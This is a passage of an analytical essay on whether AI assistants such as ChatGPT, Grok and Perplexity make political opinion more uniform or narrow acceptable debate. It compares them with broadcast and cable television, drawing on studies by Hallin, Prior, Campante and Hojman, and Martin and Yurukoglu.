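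Neither finding is specific to political writing, but people do use assistants for it. Zu classed 13 per cent of political messages as writing or drafting. Besides these, many of the requests for help with documents involve translating or summarizing official texts. Chatterji and colleagues found that, across all subjects, about two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change a text the user has supplied, for example by editing or translating it. If political writing follows the same pattern, assistants more often rework views that users have already put into words than write views for them. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this situation and found that small shifts from many edits added up to a larger shift in opinion.

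But similar wording is poor evidence of similar opinions. Suppose two residents ask the same assistant to improve their letters to the city council. One letter begins, "I am writing to express my strong support for a cap on rents, which would provide much-needed stability." The other begins, "I am writing to express my strong opposition to a cap on rents, which would discourage much-needed construction." A program that compares vocabulary would score the letters as very similar, although the residents disagree about the cap. Two supporters of a cap who write their own letters might have hardly any words in common.

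A politician can also pick up the word "delve" from a chatbot without changing their position on any policy. To learn whether assistants change positions too, researchers could collect people's letters about rent policy before and after an assistant edits them. Readers who don't know which versions were edited would then place each letter on a scale from abolishing rent rules to seizing all rented buildings. If the edited letters shared more words but were as far apart on the scale as the originals, the assistants would have made the writing style more alike without reducing the disagreement.

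Edited texts could still affect the Overton window by changing what other people see. Suppose a resident drafts a letter demanding that the city seize all rented buildings, and the assistant softens this to "a greater role for public ownership". She still favours seizure, but the council receives a milder letter. If this happens often, councillors may conclude that nobody wants seizure, and the perceived norm will narrow even though private opinion hasn't changed. The researchers would therefore also need to measure perceived norms among the edited letters' readers.

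### Public fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

On X, people can ask a chatbot about another person's post and receive the answer in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check claims between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. The habit has lasted. In March 2026 tens of thousands of X users a day were asking Grok to check something, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

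Users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The bots rated only posts that somebody had chosen to question, so these ratings don't measure the accuracy of Republicans' posts in general.

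When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third or so they disagreed more mildly. The researchers also compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. These posts may have been unusually hard to judge, so 64 per cent is a better standard for the bots than perfect agreement. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

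Grok and Perplexity contradict each other on one post in seven, so they do not yet give the public a single shared account of the facts. If Republicans keep asking Grok and Democrats keep asking Perplexity, the two groups will sometimes receive opposite verdicts on the same claim. This resembles the earlier model in which two assistants with different centres preserve disagreement, although these two bots usually agree or differ only mildly.

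Renault and colleagues also tested the effect of fact-checks in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's verdict made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An assistant's name can evidently change how people receive its answer, and auditing the text alone would not reveal this.

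These results concern factual claims, on which the bot gives a verdict, so we can learn little from them about both-sides answers on rents or taxes. The verdicts are public, though, so they may also affect perceived norms. Someone who sees "false" appear beneath her post knows that other users can see it too, and she may become more reluctant to repeat the claim even if she still believes it. The experiment measured the accuracy of people's beliefs but did not measure what they thought was acceptable to post.

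### Has ordinary use changed opinion?

Researchers would need to compare people whose use of assistants differed for reasons unrelated to politics to show that assistants make people's views more moderate or change perceived norms in daily life. A limited search found no study that had done this using panel data, a service ban, an outage or a 2026 election survey. Kim and colleagues' experiment, with its follow-up survey, came closest, but it tested a single conversation with a bot playing a partisan. The Princeton audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not its users' opinions.

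A panel survey would be better than a single comparison of users with non-users, but it would not settle the question by itself. If people who begin using a chatbot in September are more moderate by November, they may have begun using it because they were undecided and wanted to hear both sides, and might have become more moderate without it.

An outage would avoid this problem if it cut some people off at random. The gap of about four months in WildChat's GPT-4 data is unlikely to help, because it affected one small site, its users could go elsewhere, and nobody surveyed their opinions before and after. A national ban would affect many more people, but bans usually coincide with other political events that could also change opinions.

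Researchers could instead vary use themselves by giving a random half of a large panel a free subscription. This would be expensive, because the likely effects are small and detecting them would take a large sample. If a year of extra use moved opinion by 0.05 standard deviations, a study would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If only half of the people given a subscription used the assistant more, the average effect would be half as large and each group would need about 25,000 people.

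Qiu and colleagues suggest a more practical method, a browser extension that alters the answers people receive. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive either ordinary answers or fuller both-sides answers for several months, then ask about their own opinions and what they think their neighbours would accept. But the average volunteer would have about one political conversation a month and see only about six altered answers in half a year, so the study would do better to recruit people who already ask about politics every week.

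## Broadcast television as a precedent

ChatGPT is about four years old, so nobody can yet observe how decades of centrist answers would affect public debate. Television has a longer history. From the 1950s to the 1970s, most Americans who watched the news watched ABC, CBS or NBC, and all three aimed for the political middle. Television's arrival seems to have drawn members of Congress closer together politically, but the Overton window moved a long way during the same decades.

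### A digital Walter Cronkite

The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, compares chatbots to Walter Cronkite, who presented the *CBS Evening News* and usually ended it with the words "And that's the way it is". Mihm argues that in the 1950s and 1960s a few networks served a mass audience, so most people got much the same information. He thinks this arrangement oversimplified events and pushed dissenters to the margins, but worked well against polarisation. Then a 1984 law opened the cable market, and by 1998 the United States had 174 national cable networks, up from 82 six years earlier. The internet and social media divided the audience further.

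Mihm expects chatbots to reverse this trend. People increasingly accept a single AI summary instead of clicking through links that suit them, as they once did. He argues that the summary will tend toward the middle, because a language model produces the likeliest answer given its training text.

But if most of the training text on a subject takes one side, the most likely answer will too, and developers also adjust their models after that training. In The Washington Post's audit, most of ChatGPT's answers were one-sided. Mihm's evidence about users is also weaker than it looks. He cites a journal study in which people moderated their views after talking to chatbots, but this appears to be the study by Hruschka and Appel, who had instructed their bots to oppose each participant's most extreme position.

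His historical argument is that the networks reduced disagreement and kept some views out of the debate. The second claim is closer to the Overton window, and a theory from journalism studies explains how the networks could have excluded views even if every reporter tried to be fair.

### How neutral reporting sets limits

Daniel Hallin set out the theory in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on American coverage of Vietnam. He divided political subjects into three spheres by how journalists treat them. In the sphere of consensus, they assume everyone agrees and feel free to say "we". In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which contains the standard political disputes, they stay neutral and report both sides. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore views or ridicule them.

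A reporter's duty to be balanced applies only to legitimate controversy. A reporter can meet it by giving two senators equal time on the size of a tax cut, without mentioning anyone who wants to abolish private property. The Fairness Doctrine, a former American regulation, made the same distinction. It required broadcasters to balance opposing political views but did not require them to reserve time for Communists.

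The networks had commercial reasons to stay within these limits, since unusual opinions might drive away part of a mass audience. They also depended on politicians, diplomats and other official sources. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews quotes the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, who wrote that the networks encouraged viewers to see positions outside these limits as "suspicious and potentially illegitimate".

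The boundaries moved during the Vietnam War. In the early years of the war, leaders of both parties agreed that the United States should stop communism there. Journalists reported disputes about tactics but often treated people who opposed the war itself as a problem of public order. As officials and members of Congress began to disagree openly, especially around the Tet offensive of early 1968, opposition to the war became one side of a respectable dispute, and the networks covered it that way. Hallin therefore argued that television coverage mostly followed a split among politicians, and he rejected the popular belief that hostile coverage had turned the country against the war.

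An assistant giving a both-sides answer also has to decide which views count as sides before it can balance them. Gemini treated the Post's question about conquering territory as a legitimate controversy, while the other five models left out the case in favour, as a network newscast would probably have done. A model trained on decades of news coverage may also have learned which views journalists counted as sides, although no audit has tested this.

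Hallin's theory describes what journalists do and does not measure how audiences respond.

### Television's arrival and Congress

The strongest evidence for Mihm's history comes from *Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2010), which uses accidental differences in when counties got television. Some counties got it years before others because the United States banned the construction of television stations during the Second World War and regulators froze new licences from 1948 until the early 1950s. *Media and Polarization* compares changes in about 2,900 counties between 1940 and 1967, allowing for permanent differences between counties and for trends in each region.

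Campante and Hojman measured polarisation by how far each county's member of the House of Representatives was from that year's average across all counties. They used a left–right scale that political scientists derive from votes in Congress. Each additional year of television reduced this distance by about 0.0056 points, which adds up to 0.11 points, or about one standard deviation, over two decades. Distance from a fixed midpoint also fell, by a little more than half as much.

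Television could have had this effect in two ways. Viewers who all saw similar, moderate programmes might have become more alike in their opinions, and politicians might have followed them. Or television might have interested more people in politics and led them to vote. These new voters would mostly have been moderates, so candidates would have moved toward the centre to win them even if nobody's opinions had changed.

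Campante and Hojman's results don't fit the second explanation, which implies that turnout rose and that the effect was strongest in poorer, less educated counties, where fewer people had followed politics in newspapers. The effect was more than five times as large in the richest third of counties as in the poorest. Turnout tended to fall, though not significantly once they controlled for the counties' populations. They found similar evidence in radio, which began with varied local stations before national networks took over. Polarisation was lower where more people listened to network stations, but they found no such link for independent stations. In the journal version, *Media and polarization* (2013), they again concluded that television worked mainly by changing people's views.

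They inferred this change from politicians' behaviour and did not measure the public's opinions. Their main measure also compares each representative with the average for the same year, so the distances would have stayed the same if every member of the House had moved 0.2 points to the left. The study can therefore detect a narrower range of positions in Congress, which is close to what Overton had in mind, but it cannot show whether television kept that range from shifting left or right.

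Television also arrived too late to have started the trend. House polarisation had already fallen much further in the 1920s and 1930s than it did between the 1940s and the 1960s. Campante and Hojman suggest that television and radio amplified changes that had begun elsewhere in society.

### What cable changed

If a few similar channels brought people together, the arrival of many different ones should have driven them apart. But Arceneaux (2014) points out in *Why you shouldn't blame polarization on partisan news* that Congress had begun to polarise well before Fox News and MSNBC launched in the mid-1990s, so the two channels can't have started that polarisation.

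Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, has a different explanation. In the network era, people with little interest in politics watched the evening news because the other channels were showing news too. They learned a little, and some of them voted. According to Prior's book *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), cable reached a third of households by 1983 and more than half by 1989, which let these viewers watch films or sport instead. Media Confidential's *What Drives Political Partisanship?* (2013) repeats his line that the culprit was "not Fox News, but ESPN, HBO, and other early cable channels".

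This can polarise elections without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that 45 partisans and 20 moderates vote in a district, so moderates make up 31 per cent of voters. If cable entertainment draws 10 of the moderates away from politics and they stop voting, while all the partisans still vote, the moderates' share falls to 18 per cent and candidates have less reason to appeal to them.

Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 to test the idea and interviewed most of them again in 2003. He asked them to rank types of programme and tested their political knowledge both times. Among people with neither cable nor a home internet connection, a taste for entertainment made almost no difference to their knowledge at the second interview, once he accounted for their knowledge at the first. Among people with both, those who disliked news scored about 2 points lower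 than similar people who liked it best. The gap in turnout between people who preferred news and people who preferred entertainment was also wider among those with more choice.

In a later review, *Media and Political Polarization*, Prior (2013) found that most Americans still held fairly moderate views and that opinions on many issues had moved closer together. Most large news outlets had also stayed near the centre. In one study he discusses, 16 of 20 outlets fell in the middle third of an ideological scale, compared with 3 of 100 senators. This counts against Mihm's argument, because the end of the networks' dominance seems to have changed who paid attention and who voted more than what most people thought.

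Partisan channels did influence some viewers. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) measured this by comparing places where Fox News had different channel numbers, since people watch a channel more when its number is low. Fox News might be on channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in another, often because the local cable companies had upgraded their equipment at different times. A typical difference in channel number led people with the lower number to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week, which raised the Republican share of their presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points.

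Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose channels they agree with and the channels also change their views. They estimated that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. In the model, cable news could account for an increase in public polarisation about as large as the one surveys recorded over a decade. But Yurukoglu called that increase "fairly modest" in an interview with the American Economic Association, and said it was much smaller than the increase in polarisation in Congress.

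| Research | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of television | Counties that got it earlier or later | Politicians' positions | Distance from the average fell by about one standard deviation in 20 years |
| Spread of cable and the internet | People with more or less choice of media | Knowledge and turnout | Knowledge gap of about 2 points between news and entertainment fans with both, almost none with neither |
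| Fox News | Places where it had a lower or higher channel number | Presidential votes | 0.3 points more Republican for 2.5 extra minutes a week |

Politicians also responded to Fox News directly. Clinton and Enamorado (2012), in *The Fox News Factor*, found that its spread slightly changed the positions House members took but did not affect which of them won re-election. Later research based on channel numbers found that Fox News helped Tea Party candidates, who came from the fringe of the Republican Party, raise money and win votes in the 2010 primaries.

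However, a medium has no fixed political effect. *Something Biased This Way Comes* (Mateen and Romero, 2024) found that Republicans became more likely to win House elections where Sinclair, a conservative-leaning broadcaster, took over a station. Bühler and a colleague found that television's arrival reduced turnout only in districts with public television. By the same reasoning, a chatbot will bring people together only if its developer keeps its answers centrist.

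### How outside views reached the networks

None of this research measured which views people thought were acceptable, so the best evidence is the political change of the network era, which shows that centrist news did not stop the window from moving. In the early 1960s, southern states still enforced segregation by law. Congress outlawed segregation in public places in 1964 and protected Black Americans' right to vote in 1965. In 1968, Senators Eugene McCarthy and Robert Kennedy sought the Democratic presidential nomination as opponents of the Vietnam War, a position that had been on the fringe only a few years earlier.

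The civil rights movement reached viewers by creating events that the networks could not treat as routine. In March 1965 ABC interrupted its Sunday film to show Alabama state troopers beating peaceful marchers at Selma. Viewers who would not have chosen a programme about voting rights saw why people were marching for those rights. By then the movement had spent years building support through churches, Black newspapers and local organizations, none of which needed the networks' approval.

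The networks' reliance on official sources had kept opponents of the Vietnam War out of televised debate, but it helped them get in once some of them held office. In 1966 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under J. William Fulbright, held televised hearings at which senators and former officials questioned the war. The networks might have shown a student with the same criticisms only as a protester, but they could hardly treat a committee chairman's views as outside legitimate debate.

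This history is also consistent with some entrenchment. Perhaps opposition to the war would have become respectable sooner if the networks had listened to protesters before senators did. Nobody can say how long any delay was, because there was no similar country without networks for comparison. But the networks followed the politicians of the day, so their centre was never far out of date. In the earlier models, an assistant whose developer retrained it frequently slowed changes in opinion slightly, while one with a fixed centre eventually stopped them.

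Sweden is a more recent case of a narrow debate. In 2013 the political scientist Henrik Oscarsson used the term "opinion corridor" for the limits of what people could comfortably say there. He thought people rarely said, for example, that Sweden should take fewer refugees, although 40 per cent of Swedes agreed. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, but the corridor's existence is disputed, and one columnist called the term a rhetorical device that the far right used to undermine social stability. If the corridor existed, it did not last. The Sweden Democrats, who campaign against immigration, have since become one of the country's largest parties.

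### Where the comparison breaks down

Television viewers knew that a network sent everyone the same broadcast. Someone who watched Cronkite could assume that her neighbours had heard the same report, which gave her some idea of what they would consider normal. An assistant's answers are private, so even if millions of people receive nearly the same answer about rents, each sees only her own and has less reason to change her mind about what others accept. Uniform answers might therefore make opinions more alike without affecting perceived norms as strongly as television did.

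Privacy can also help people explore ideas. Cesi Cruz, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people ask chatbots questions they would never ask a friend, because they don't fear looking uninformed or disloyal to their group. A tenant could ask for the best case against rent control without her neighbours knowing.

AI assistants' answers may also be less uniform than a broadcast. ChatGPT's memory changed its answers about the midterms only slightly, but Li and Wu (2026) found that ChatGPT-generated comments on Reddit's largest political forum tended to echo the post they replied to. They attribute to this echoing the forum's growing ideological polarisation, which is the opposite of what Mihm expects.

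Critics could also hold a network to account for what it broadcast. If the evening news ignored a march, the organizers and rival newspapers could point to the omission, and scholars could examine the coverage years later. When an assistant leaves a position out of one person's answer, usually nobody else sees it. Auditors have to collect their own answers, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they publish. But auditors can ask an assistant any question as often as they like, while Cronkite's critics could not have him present the same story again from the other side.

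Users can also ask an assistant about positions it left out. Someone who has read about a rent cap, for example, can ask who wants to abolish all rent rules and why. Audits suggest that current assistants will usually argue for positions within ordinary party politics. An omission by an assistant is therefore easier to repair than one by a television network, but only if the user suspects that something is missing.

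Users also choose what to discuss with an assistant, whereas choosing the subject was one of the networks' main powers. The Niskanen Center's *How media incentives stoked the culture war* reports Aakaash Rao and Shakked Noy's finding that where cable news spread further, people came to see crime, immigration, race and gender as more important than economics, and candidates eventually followed. An assistant that waits for questions has less opportunity to set priorities this way, but it can still affect how people think about the subjects they raise.

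The same difference limits an assistant's power to bring people together. Network news reached people who had no interest in politics, and Prior's research suggests that this mattered a great deal. Assistants mostly discuss politics with people who ask about it, and the average ChatGPT user probably asks about once a month. An assistant is more like cable, because people who don't care about politics can use it every day for recipes and homework without encountering the subject.

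An AI assistant is also harder for outsiders to interrupt than broadcast television was. The marchers at Selma reached viewers who had tuned in to see a film. A march today can change an assistant's answers if the assistant searches the news or its developer retrains it, but only people who ask about the subject will see the difference.
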